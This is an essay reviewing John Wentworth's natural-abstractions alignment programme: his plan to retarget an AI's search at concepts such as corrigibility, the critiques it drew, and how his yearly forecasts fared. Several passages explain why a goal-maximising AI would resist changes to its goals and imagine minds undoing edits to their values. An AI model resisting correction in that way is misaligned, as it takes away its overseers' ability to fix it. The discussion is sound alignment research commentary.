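Wentworth originally wanted to aim AI at human values. By the time of *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he had decided that researchers should find out by experiment which goals an AI's internal language can express. The candidates included human values, corrigibility, doing what the user means and imitating people. He guessed that the last two would be easier to express than human values, which remained his long-term target. The goal might not match any single concept in the AI, so engineers might have to write it as a combination of concepts.

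The change didn't affect his daily work, since every candidate requires an understanding of abstraction. But it made the argument less demanding, because an AI with no usable concept of human values might still have a usable concept of accepting correction.

Wentworth had previously ignored corrigibility because descriptions of it looked like unrelated tricks. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had also found it incompatible with maximising expected utility, the standard model of rational choice. An agent that maximises a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist changes to that goal, because it would then achieve less of the original one. When Wentworth looked at this work again, he was unimpressed and concluded that the researchers had tried a few quick fixes that failed.

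An argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, made him more hopeful. An AI that builds a second AI, knowing it may have made mistakes, would probably want the second AI to accept correction, and so would an alien engineer. Corrigibility might therefore have a simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values. A reader objected that this argument is circular. If corrigibility isn't already a natural idea, an AI would build its successor some other way, perhaps by giving it the same values, and nobody would have non-human examples of corrigibility to learn from. Wentworth said only that corrigibility might turn out to be a coherent concept.

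Another reader argued for "do what I mean" as the goal. The reader's reasoning was that any advanced mind must constantly turn short, high-level descriptions into detailed plans, so it probably has concepts for doing this, and that following an instruction as intended is the same kind of problem. Wentworth largely agreed but wasn't sure how safe the goal would be.

Researchers in the program returned to these subjects in 2024. They described what a good theory of word meaning should look like in terms of natural latents, and the theorem about Solomonoff inductors showed how two idealised minds could attach a word to the same group of objects. Wentworth and Lorell suggested that corrigibility is closely related to what makes something a good tool. They also proposed a model of human values in which people don't know their values directly and treat feelings of reward as evidence about them.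 Wentworth said this model resolved his most pressing confusions about what kind of thing human values are. The work on corrigibility and values proposed what to look for, but it didn't prove that either is a natural abstraction or find either inside a network.

### Concepts that depend on the mind

A reader of John Wentworth's 2025 update objected that love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for people but not for AI systems. What counts as funny depends on the kind of mind judging it, unlike the energy of a gas, which is the same whoever measures it. An earlier reader had made a similar point about justice, which seems to depend on social instincts that evolution could have shaped differently.

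One reply is that people's concepts affect the world. Wentworth agreed that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it, since anyone predicting their behaviour then needs it too. For example, a system that predicts which films will be popular needs some concept of humour, even if it has no sense of humour itself. An AI trained on human writing and behaviour should therefore predict them better if it learns what people mean by "love".

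The reader's further point is harder to answer. People's values change as they learn and reflect, and how they change may also depend on how human minds work. An AI could predict people's current judgments about love very accurately and still extend the concept to new situations in ways they would reject on reflection. People also misjudge their own values. Someone may sincerely say for years that they love an activity before realising it makes them miserable, and a perfect translation of their stated wishes would preserve the mistake.

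Yudkowsky's proposed solution, called coherent extrapolated volition, is to aim an AI at what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The reader doubted that an AI would form this concept without being taught it, or that anyone could point a search process at it. A possible alternative is to build an AI with a more humanlike mind. Another participant replied that such an AI would be more likely to contain human value concepts, but engineers would be no better at pointing to them. That seems right, so sharing concepts with an AI can't make up for failing to locate them.

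### Small errors at the edges

Even if an AI and humans share a concept, they could disagree about borderline cases. One reader of the 2022 update accepted that an AI would learn the concept of a tree, but worried that the AI's safety could depend on details such as whether a palm counts as one. For a goal that mentions people, the borderline cases might include embryos, patients in a permanent coma and digital copies of human minds.

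Wentworth replied that this treats concepts as sharp definitions instead of clusters, and that the natural abstraction is a summary of the cluster, such as its centre and spread. The reader answered that these summaries would also vary slightly with the training data, and that the AI must still draw a line somewhere to treat trees differently from other things. With many dimensions, a small shift in that line could affect a large share of cases. About 2% of a circle's area lies in the outer 1% of its radius, compared with more than 99.99% of the volume of a 1,000-dimensional ball.

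In *The Plan − 2023 Version* Wentworth argues that approximation is harmless if it holds everywhere. Let U measure how good a plan really is and V how good it is according to the AI's goal, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the AI chooses plan a, which has the highest V, and the truly best plan is b, then

U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε.

If an AI chooses using an approximation of our values that is off by at most 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100, its choice is at most 2 points worse than the best one. Disasters happen when the approximation fails completely in some situations. The number of nails and their total weight are both good measures of output for a factory that makes ordinary nails. In a well-known story about Soviet planning, however, a factory judged by number made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails, and when planners switched to weight, it made a few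 enormous ones.

This argument shows what an aligned AI would need, but the program's theorems don't provide it. They measure errors in bits averaged over all situations, so rare situations hardly count. If an AI's concept leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether something is a person in only one situation in a million, this adds just a millionth of a bit to the average. But a powerful planner might create that situation because it scores well under the goal.

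Wentworth's evidence that sufficiently robust concepts exist comes from information theory. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. If they only make the leaked signal uncorrelated with the secret, an eavesdropper may still recover the secret using more complicated statistics. No analysis of the signal can recover it once the mutual information between the two is zero. Mutual information is a convincing example of a concept that survives strong pressure, but nobody has a comparable definition of "person".

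His claim that natural abstractions form a discrete set may help with a different kind of error, where engineers describe a concept slightly wrongly. If no other natural abstraction is very close to "person", they should still pick out the right one. But people who share a word still argue about borderline cases, so engineers could find the right cluster and still not know where its edge should be. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* makes the related objection that even if an AI has concepts for the things people care about, those concepts could be very fuzzy.

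### Does an AI have a search to retarget?

Shah thought the premise about a general search process would probably be false for the systems that matter. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans. It might compare ten good ones, but then most of its intelligence would lie in how it came up with those ten. If the goal used for the final comparison were changed, the network would still be choosing among plans it had devised for a different goal.

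Wentworth replied that good search methods use shortcuts instead of trying every possibility, and that many of these shortcuts apply to any goal in a given environment. For example, a program solving a maze can guide its search by the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring the walls. This works for any start and exit. He imagined an AI that breaks a problem into smaller ones and runs the same search on each. Engineers would change only the outermost goal, and the AI would still choose its own subgoals. Shah accepted that an AI could work this way but expected real systems to depend more on skills specific to their training.

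Another participant used the chess program Stockfish as an example. It combines a general search with shortcuts for judging who is likely to win and tables of solved endgames. If someone changed its goal to getting as many pawns as possible, the shortcuts would mislead it and the tables would have to be recomputed. The reply was that an AI general enough to be very dangerous must handle many tasks it was not trained on. This partly answers the objection, but a general AI can still be much better at some goals than others. A retargeted AI might therefore be less capable than its competitors, which would matter if other developers didn't retarget theirs.

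Wentworth also noted that if dangerous intelligence requires a general search process, an AI without one may not be very dangerous. The method would then fail mainly on less dangerous AIs, but this depends on the same uncertain claim about how intelligence works.

The two also disagreed about whether anyone could retarget an adult human's search process, even with complete access to the brain. Shah doubted it. Wentworth thought it was basically possible, though the retargeted person would pursue the goal far more single-mindedly than a normal human. As evidence, he listed tasks that a colleague had handled at work, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and dealing with neighbours' complaints at a party. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) opens with the same list.

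### Fifty years on one problem

A participant in the discussion of John Wentworth's 2025 update argued that being able to work on many tasks is very different from storing an ultimate goal in a single place in the mind. With perhaps another century of research, scientists might be able to edit a person's brain to make them work on a math problem for ten minutes, but the person's habits, drives, principles and relationships would then take over again.

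To test the idea, the participant imagined someone spending 50 years alone on an island with plenty of supplies, and asked whether a small edit at the beginning could make this person spend much of that time on one hard problem in algebraic number theory. To solve it, they would need to ask open-ended questions, such as which simpler cases to try and which related problems to study. The same habit would lead them to ask why they were working on the problem. Preventing them from asking this might damage the thinking they needed to solve it. If they could still ask, they would need an answer that still satisfied them decades later.

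One possible answer is a false memory of hidden overseers who will take the person home once the problem is solved. This would work only if a real offer would too, and then the edit would be unnecessary. Another is a deep interest in the problem, like Andrew Wiles's interest in Fermat's Last Theorem. Scientists might be able to strengthen a mathematician's existing interest. For an unfamiliar problem, they would first have to create an interest in many related questions, and identifying those questions could be a large part of solving the problem. An invented religion in which the problem was sacred would have the difficulties of both approaches.

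The main reply was that people can easily make plans for goals they don't hold. A peaceful person can plan an invasion in a board game about as well as they plan a holiday. So over short periods, the ability to plan seems largely separate from the goals it serves. An edit that could start this kind of exercise and keep it from ending would redirect a great deal of intelligence. The participant who proposed the island agreed about short periods but still doubted that the effect could last. After a few more hours of thought, they became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, provided that losing about nine-tenths of the person's potential effort was acceptable.

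An AI might be easier to redirect than a person. Engineers could build one with a goal separate from its search process, and today's language models already take on many different tasks from written instructions. But following instructions for one task is closer to the ten-minute edit than to the 50-year one. The participant expected the values of advanced AI to be spread throughout the system too, with no clear boundary between its goals and its understanding. If so, giving it precise new values might be about as hard as building a new mind with those values from the start.

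### Keeping the goal as the AI grows

As an AI learns, the concepts that define its goal may change. Wentworth expects natural abstractions to survive most such changes. For example, when people first saw cells in wood under a microscope, they learned something new about trees, but their concept of a tree still referred to the same objects.

The translation theorem gives some support to this view if Alice is the AI before it learns something and Bob is the same AI afterwards. But the theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, and learning usually changes predictions. It also can't settle cases that the old concept never covered. For example, an AI that discovers how to copy human minds would have to decide whether the copies are people, and its earlier concept of a person might not contain an answer.

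Even if the goal kept its meaning, the AI might stop pursuing it. The participant who proposed the island thought that many minds would naturally try to undo changes to their values, and that the parts of the mind that the edit didn't touch might have more influence in the long term. Wentworth suggested retargeting the search repeatedly during training, starting while the search was only partly formed, so that the AI never had time to develop a different goal.

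He didn't think the basic method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be fatal and engineers would get no second chance. It might be acceptable for moderately intelligent systems, although he also wanted an AI competent enough to keep its goal intact when its concepts changed. Engineers could give such a system a limited task, such as working out how to make digital copies of human minds, and rely on those copies to help control later AI. The participant doubted there would be time, because an AI that could solve a century-long problem in a month could probably also do years of AI research in a day, so it might remain at a suitable level for only a few days.

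## How the leaders and outside reviewers judged progress

If a suitable AI would stay at the right level for only a few days, its developers would need to have the theory finished beforehand. Since 2021, Wentworth has published estimates of how quickly the theory is developing, mostly in *The Plan*, which he writes around the end of each year. They cover the odds of success, progress compared with what he had expected, the work that remains, and the time until AI becomes powerful enough to threaten human survival. The odds of success can fall even when the project is ahead of schedule, if AI is advancing faster still.

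| Date | Odds | Progress against expectation | Work remaining | Time until powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | – | Slower than he would have liked | "Very close" to a program that extracts abstractions from a simulation | – |
| December 2021 | Better than even that the plan works in time | – | Algorithms in the first half of 2022, a paradigm for the field in about 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
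| December 2022 | Slightly better than in 2021 | Theory well ahead, practice slightly behind | About 7 years | 9 to 14 years |
| December 2023 | – | – | A theorem linking networks to their environments, and a first product | – |
| December 2024 | Below 50% for a good outcome | Far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from two people | Needs three to four times the current productivity | About 10 years, or 2 to 3 |
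| December 2025 | – | – | The next step in the theory is unknown | – |

A dash means that he gave no estimate. Separately, he once gave about a 70% chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and later raised this to at least 85%. He was less sure that human values as a whole are a natural abstraction. So the fall in his odds for the plan doesn't necessarily mean he doubted the hypothesis.

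### Better than even

In September 2021, at the end of the six months he had set aside for the project, Wentworth felt very close to its first milestone, the extraction program. His update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* lists three remaining tasks: finding out what forms a deterministic constraint can take, proving or disproving his guess about the general form of abstractions, and turning that form into an efficient algorithm. The first two were open mathematical problems, and it is very hard to predict how long those take.

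Three months later, in the first edition of *The Plan*, he gave his approach to alignment a better than even chance of working in time. His median estimate for the arrival of powerful AI was 10 to 15 years, which he described as a gut feeling.

His optimism depended heavily on his view that alignment researchers didn't yet know which questions to ask or which tools would answer them, but would within about five years. He thought an algorithm for extracting abstractions would probably help bring this about. Researchers could use it to measure whether a trained network had a concept of a tree, much as physicists used the thermometer to measure what they had previously only been able to argue about. He hoped to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, after which engineers would apply them to neural networks while he worked on other things.

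He also had to explain why he would move faster than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had made slow progress on similar questions. He answered that the institute had mostly asked how to design a machine with particular properties, such as one that could prove things about its successors. He wanted to know how agents of every kind work, which would let him check his ideas against bacteria, animals and markets.

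Two years later he described one such check, made some years earlier. He had searched the equations biologists fitted to *E. coli*'s responses to nearby chemicals for a simple probabilistic model of the bacterium's surroundings. The results were extremely unstable because the definition he was using left the answer badly underdetermined. This supports his view that living systems can expose a poor definition, but it doesn't show that the general question is easier to answer than the institute's.

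### A good first year

By December 2022 Wentworth had missed the target for his algorithms, but he was slightly more optimistic in that year's edition of *The Plan* than before. He explained that the better than even odds had included an allowance for unpleasant surprises. Extrapolating from the rate of progress, he had privately estimated eight years, with about three for the core concepts and five for making them work in practice, and some overlap. After one year, he thought that about seven remained and that he might be slightly ahead.

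He felt on schedule despite missing the target because theory had advanced considerably faster than he expected and the practical work was only mildly behind. He had also spent less time on both than he planned. He had accepted nearly every invitation to a conference or workshop in the first half of the year, which he regretted, and had spent much of the rest training new researchers. He warned that fast theory combined with slow practice can mean a theory is drifting away from reality, but he thought the gap was still too small to worry about. Theory was less far ahead than he believed, because one of the year's advances, the proof about exponential families, turned out to be wrong.

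He was also encouraged that Scott Garrabrant and the prominent alignment theorist Paul Christiano had both arrived at roughly the problem he was working on, and he thought researchers who study the insides of neural networks were heading the same way. He gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would be working mainly on decoding the internal language of these networks.

### Two reviews in March 2023

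People who wanted the program to succeed published two critical reviews of it on LessWrong, twelve days apart. Chan, Lang and Jenner published theirs on 16 March 2023. They thought abstraction was an important subject for alignment and were glad someone was working on it, but they disagreed with Wentworth about how far the work had come. He had written that the core theory was 80% nailed down, but they counted several unanswered questions as part of the core, including how minds store abstractions and what happens in finite systems.

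The reviewers pointed out that nearly two years had passed since Wentworth announced the project, and more than three since he began work on abstraction, without a major experiment. In April, September and December 2021, he had expected to run experiments soon. The theory was originally supposed to make those experiments possible, but the reviewers weren't sure it had brought the experiments much closer. Meanwhile, researchers who examined networks directly were already learning whether different networks develop the same features.

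Wentworth replied that he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though he couldn't necessarily show it to others. He was still working out details, and for those it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. He ran experiments when he expected to learn from them, not to produce an impressive proof for outsiders. This is a sensible way to choose his own next step, but it leaves other people without the evidence promised in the 2021 plan.

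He also doubted that researchers could get far by examining networks without a theory. The reviewers had argued that someone who understands a network's inputs and how it transforms them can test ideas about what its internal states mean. Wentworth answered that a neural network is already a complete description of how it transforms its inputs, so if that were enough, there would be nothing left to explain. He said the method had worked for small, simple parts such as edge detectors but became much less useful for larger ones. One of the reviewers agreed about the larger parts but still didn't understand how Wentworth meant to use a theory of abstraction on a real network.

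Wentworth and his reviewers disagreed most about precision. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought his informal style suited a first explanation, but that exact statements and proofs should follow. They were the first to write out full proofs of the Telephone Theorem and the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, about 18 months after he published them. Wentworth had hoped that a mathematician would tidy up another of his results, but none had. The reviewers also wanted him to explain how his ideas related to existing research, so that specialists could judge what was new.

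Wentworth thought that researchers should add rigour only once they know the right definitions. He argued that academics have an incentive to make their work easy to defend, which often means inventing a convenient definition to make a proof work. One reviewer accepted much of this and admitted to inventing such definitions in past papers. The reviewer still thought more precision would help Wentworth reach true results sooner, and warned that people can think about important problems for years without producing anything others can use.

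Later events mostly support the reviewers on this point. Nobody outside could check the 2022 proof about exponential families, because Wentworth hadn't written it up. But he and Lorell published their resampling proof in August 2025, and Gillen and Harwood found a mistake in it by October. Wentworth was right that formal work on the wrong definition is wasted, since natural latents soon replaced several definitions the reviewers had formalised. Still, even a proof about a definition that is later replaced can show that a claim is false.

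Nate Soares was harsher in his review of 28 March. He shared the hope behind the program, had pursued a version of it himself without success, and had questioned Wentworth at length. He described feeling a mixture of hope, disappointment and exasperation. To Soares, Wentworth seemed to have good intuitions and to be asking important questions, but whenever Soares looked closely at a technical result, he found it "oversold and underwhelming".

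Soares gave an example from outside the theory of abstraction. Wentworth had claimed that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because a market will pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose a stranger offers a trade in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and then another in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. If both people must approve every trade, neither trade happens, although accepting both would leave each person $2 richer. Soares replied that capable traders would accept both and compensate each other, or would agree in advance to accept such offers before knowing who would benefit. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, after Soares reduced the abstract claim to this case.

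Soares thought Wentworth's theorems had the same weakness. They suggested ideas to someone who already shared Wentworth's intuitions, but didn't prove the claims he made in plain English. Soares thought this harmed trust among researchers, because few have time to check the mathematics, and asked Wentworth to be more careful. He also expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would allow very many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would largely determine which ones it used.

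Another person who had often asked Wentworth about his work didn't feel misled. Wentworth had told them that the field was at an early stage and that his mathematics was only suggestive. Soares had heard similar caveats but still thought Wentworth had exaggerated his results. In discussing a draft of the review, Soares asked Wentworth whether he had meant the theorems to be only suggestive. Wentworth said no and sent him a quotation as evidence.

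Wentworth conceded that their discussions, about a year earlier, took place when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak. That was around the time of the first two editions of *The Plan*, so his high estimate probably made both editions too optimistic.

In a later retrospective, one of the earlier review's three authors stood by its criticisms but regretted not conveying the overall disagreement more clearly, since Wentworth's writing was "wildly more optimistic" than the reviewer's own view. They had written the review partly because newcomers to the field seemed too optimistic about the program. By the time of the retrospective, people were discussing natural abstractions much less.

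### From a breakthrough to worse odds

Wentworth gave no new odds in the December 2023 edition of *The Plan*, but the work had gone well. The definition of natural latents dealt with two of the reviewers' main objections because it applies to finite systems and allows for error. It also works with any probabilistic model, whereas several earlier results needed a network of variables with a known structure. Wentworth thought the most important gap was an account of concepts that involve no uncertainty, such as those of pure mathematics, and hoped mathematicians who study abstract structure would provide it.

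The 2023 post also explains how he and Lorell decided whether their theory was improving. They spent most of their time talking through test cases, such as a simulated solid object that a programmer could represent in four ways:

- as connected particles that move around;
- as a fixed grid of cells that light up wherever the object is;
- as particles that the program sometimes replaces with a new set;
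- as a grid whose cells change position.

The object is the same in each case, though the variables differ, so a good theory should find it every time. When an idea held up in these conversations, they spent a few days testing it in a simple program, such as the Game of Life, a model magnet or a simulation of reacting chemicals.

This is a quick way to discard bad ideas, and it addresses the reviewers' concern about the choice of variables. But the same two people invented the ideas, chose the cases and judged the results. They wanted a product partly because customers would be independent judges. According to *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, Wentworth also raised the possibility of releasing products to test his hypotheses when he applied for a later grant.

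The image editor failed, and in December 2024 Wentworth lowered his odds, writing that his chance of a good outcome was now "definitely below 50%". His 2021 estimate was for something narrower, the chance of his own plan working in time. Since a good outcome could also come about in other ways, the chance of the plan working must have been below 50% too.

He attributed the change to having largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on its questions and methods, not to the failed editor. Much of his earlier optimism had come from that hope, since agreement would speed up everyone's work. He and Lorell would have to do more themselves, with help from fewer people on narrower projects. His two-year forecast, which gave a 40% chance that the field would turn to the internal language of networks, had also come due. He didn't score it, but he wrote that interpretability researchers were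 mistaken to concentrate on language models.

Earlier in 2024 he and Lorell had estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. He thought this was difficult but plausible, because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, and a successful product would help by testing their ideas quickly. He didn't say what deadline he had in mind. If it was ten years, they had 30 to 40 years of work left at their current pace, compared with the seven years he had estimated in 2022.

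He thought the news was less dire than it sounded, because the two of them had achieved far more than he would have expected in 2020. Both assessments can be true, since they had done well for two people but the plan had originally relied on a whole field.

A reader reminded Wentworth of his 2022 warning about theory running ahead of practice and asked how the practical side had gone since. He said it had been about as hard as he expected. That is consistent with his private schedule, which allowed five years for the practical side. But the schedule allowed only about three years for the core concepts, and that period ended in December 2024.

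A year later the concepts were still incomplete. In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth treats natural latents as the first core piece of a future theory and describes the search for the next piece as wide open. He doesn't give odds, estimate the remaining work or predict when powerful AI will arrive. He didn't know what the next piece would look like, so any schedule would have been little more than a guess.

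### Does the theory add much to what people knew about concepts?

In the comments on the 2025 post, two readers disputed how large the program's contribution has been. One saw little progress compared with how close to success Wentworth had seemed to believe he was. This reader had not followed the program in detail since the summer of 2024. He or she had independently tried to classify human concepts and hadn't found natural latents much help.

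The reader's main complaint was that Wentworth had jumped from a few examples straight to a general theory, a mistake Francis Bacon criticised in philosophers four centuries ago. For instance, the program uses natural latents to explain both particular objects, such as one solid body, and categories, such as trees in general, although linguists who study meaning teach the difference between the two in introductory courses. The reader recommended studying a few words in great detail, then similar words, and generalising slowly.

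The other reader agreed and went further, estimating that at least 10,000 existing contributions to the understanding of concepts were as large as Wentworth and Lorell's or larger. This reader thought that most of the work remains to be done, because human concepts depend on a great deal of mental structure that keeps developing as a person learns. The reader compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, since many separate ideas contribute to the answer and no single theorem could contain them all. The reader admitted that this was more an overall impression than an argument.

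The first reader strongly rejected the figure of 10,000. This reader was unsure that Wentworth's mathematics was useful, but ranked his general thinking about alignment third, behind Eliezer Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and particularly credited him for writing clearly. The second reader then explained that the figure counted people throughout history who had advanced the understanding of concepts by a comparable amount, and said it might be closer to 1,000 but was very unlikely to be as low as 100. This reader also placed Wentworth among the top ten people for the understanding of alignment they had shown publicly.

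By the end they disagreed less than they first seemed to, because one was mainly ranking Wentworth as an alignment thinker and the other was asking whether he was about to find a definitive theory of concepts. The number itself is not very informative, since nobody can count contributions of equal size. The comparison with an economy is more useful. If concepts depend on many unrelated mechanisms, natural latents may describe one of them correctly and still account for only a small part of how concepts work.

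That criticism applies better to Wentworth's position in 2021, when he felt very close to extracting abstractions from any simulation, than to his position in 2025, when he listed several large gaps in the theory. It also treats the theory as an account of how human minds form concepts. The translation theorem has the narrower purpose of relating one model's concepts to another's, and neither reader named an earlier result that does this.

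The complaint about objects and categories is harder to dismiss. The program applies the same two conditions to both, and a unified explanation would be an achievement if it worked, but dogs fit the conditions much less neatly than a gas does. Studying particular words closely, as the reader suggested, would be a good way to test how many ordinary concepts fit the definition, and it wouldn't require a new algorithm.

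### The forecasts and the events of 2025 and 2026

Wentworth's forecasts about AI are easier to check than his forecasts about his own work. In December 2024 he thought everything depended on whether the new language models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, would lead, perhaps with a better underlying network, to AI that could improve itself in broad ways without human help.

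His median guess was that they wouldn't and that the excitement was "very overblown", though he wasn't very confident. In that case he expected powerful AI to need another advance as large as the transformer, which would take about ten years. He also thought an AI winter, a period of falling interest and investment, was likely within a year or so. If the excitement was justified, he expected self-improving AI in two to three years.

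There has been no AI winter. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an article about a proposal by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, credits them with predicting the rise and quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026. Investment has also grown. Capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon was about $410 billion in 2025 and was expected to reach $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026).

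Wentworth forecast a winter on the condition that the excitement was overblown, so the forecast's failure is also evidence against his median guess. For example, suppose he gave 60% to the excitement being overblown and, if it was, 70% to a winter by the end of 2026. If no winter came by then, the 60% would fall to about 31%. He had already written in the 2021 edition of *The Plan* that another AI winter wouldn't shock him, but that the reasoning behind this view had led to bad predictions over the previous few years.

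The forecast for self-improving AI gave two to three years from December 2024, so it is only now coming due, between December 2026 and December 2027. AI systems have made substantial progress toward it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended tasks in AI research. Claude designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. But people chose the tasks and built the system around the model, so this isn't yet the broad, unaided self-improvement that Wentworth described.

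One reader of the 2025 post suggested a scenario between Wentworth's two, in which progress continues steadily but self-improving AI is still about five years away. This fits the absence of a winter as well as the fast scenario does, so the past two years count against the slow scenario without showing that the fast one is correct.

The new models have also changed the program's work. Twenty months after Wentworth judged the excitement overblown, Lorell used language models to prove the conjecture about stochastic and deterministic latents. Wentworth had written that if powerful AI came quickly, any good outcome would probably require AI to do much of the alignment research, and that the main limit would then be people's understanding of the problem.

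In 2023 he had illustrated this limit with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. A better expert wouldn't help much, because the client doesn't understand what to ask for. Lorell's proof shows a milder version of this problem. The researchers asked a precise question and a computer checked the answer, but they still don't know why the theorem is true. Many questions in alignment are less precise than that conjecture, and no program can check the answers.

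### Whether the standard of success changed

Wentworth's final aim has stayed fairly constant. He wants to understand abstraction well enough to find a suitable goal among an AI's concepts and point the AI at it, although he no longer insists that the goal be human values. The milestones he uses to measure progress have changed considerably.

In September 2021, John Wentworth's next milestone was a program that extracts abstractions from a simulation. That December he counted making a theory useful as part of understanding it, and wrote that if a theory doesn't work in practice, "then we're still confused". He expected the first few applications to be very hard and later ones much easier.

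In 2021 the plan was to build an extraction tool early and use its experimental results to guide the theory. By 2023 the theory had to come first. Wentworth called the new version of the tool a pragmascope. A researcher would train a network on an environment, use a theorem that nobody has proved to find the structures in the network that match natural abstractions, and translate them into a form people can read.

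In the 2023 and 2024 posts, another measure of progress was a product that customers would find useful. This standard became less prominent after the editor failed, and the main measure in the 2025 post is which theoretical problems the mathematics can address. Under the 2021 rule, natural latents would not yet count as understood, because no practical application of them has worked.

The basis of comparison changed too. In 2022 Wentworth compared his progress with a private schedule that led all the way to a solution. In 2024 he compared it with what he would have expected in 2020 from two people, which is a much easier standard to meet. He acknowledged the shortfall, though, estimating alongside this comparison that they needed to work three to four times faster. A reader of the 2022 post remarked that the field badly needed researchers who published yearly assessments of their own work.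 Without Wentworth's assessments, these comparisons would be impossible.

He looks for what he calls robust bottlenecks, problems that block many different plans. He expects work on them to remain useful whichever plan turns out to be right, so he doesn't treat his plans as commitments. For example, someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 should have learned to make prototypes quickly and to measure the electric fields inside them, because almost any successful design would have needed both. On this view, abandoning one route to a theory of abstraction doesn't mean the program has failed.

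This is a reasonable way to choose a research topic when so much is unknown. But it gives outsiders little basis for judging the choice, because a missed milestone never shows that the topic was wrong. They would need to know in advance what result would persuade Wentworth that abstraction isn't the main obstacle, or that he can't remove it in time.

He did once set a clear time limit. In 2021 and again in 2023, he wrote that he would consider a major change of strategy when powerful AI was 18 to 24 months away. He would then build the best alignment method he could from whatever he understood. He expected that to take less than a year, and the remaining time was a margin for delays. If self-improving AI arrives by the end of 2027, as his faster scenario implied, that point came no later than mid-2026. His median guess was the slower scenario, so the rule didn't strictly require a change.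 But the 2025 post no longer gives a number of months. It says that if time is short, he and Lorell will hand some work to AI and mostly keep working on the foundations "until very late in the game".
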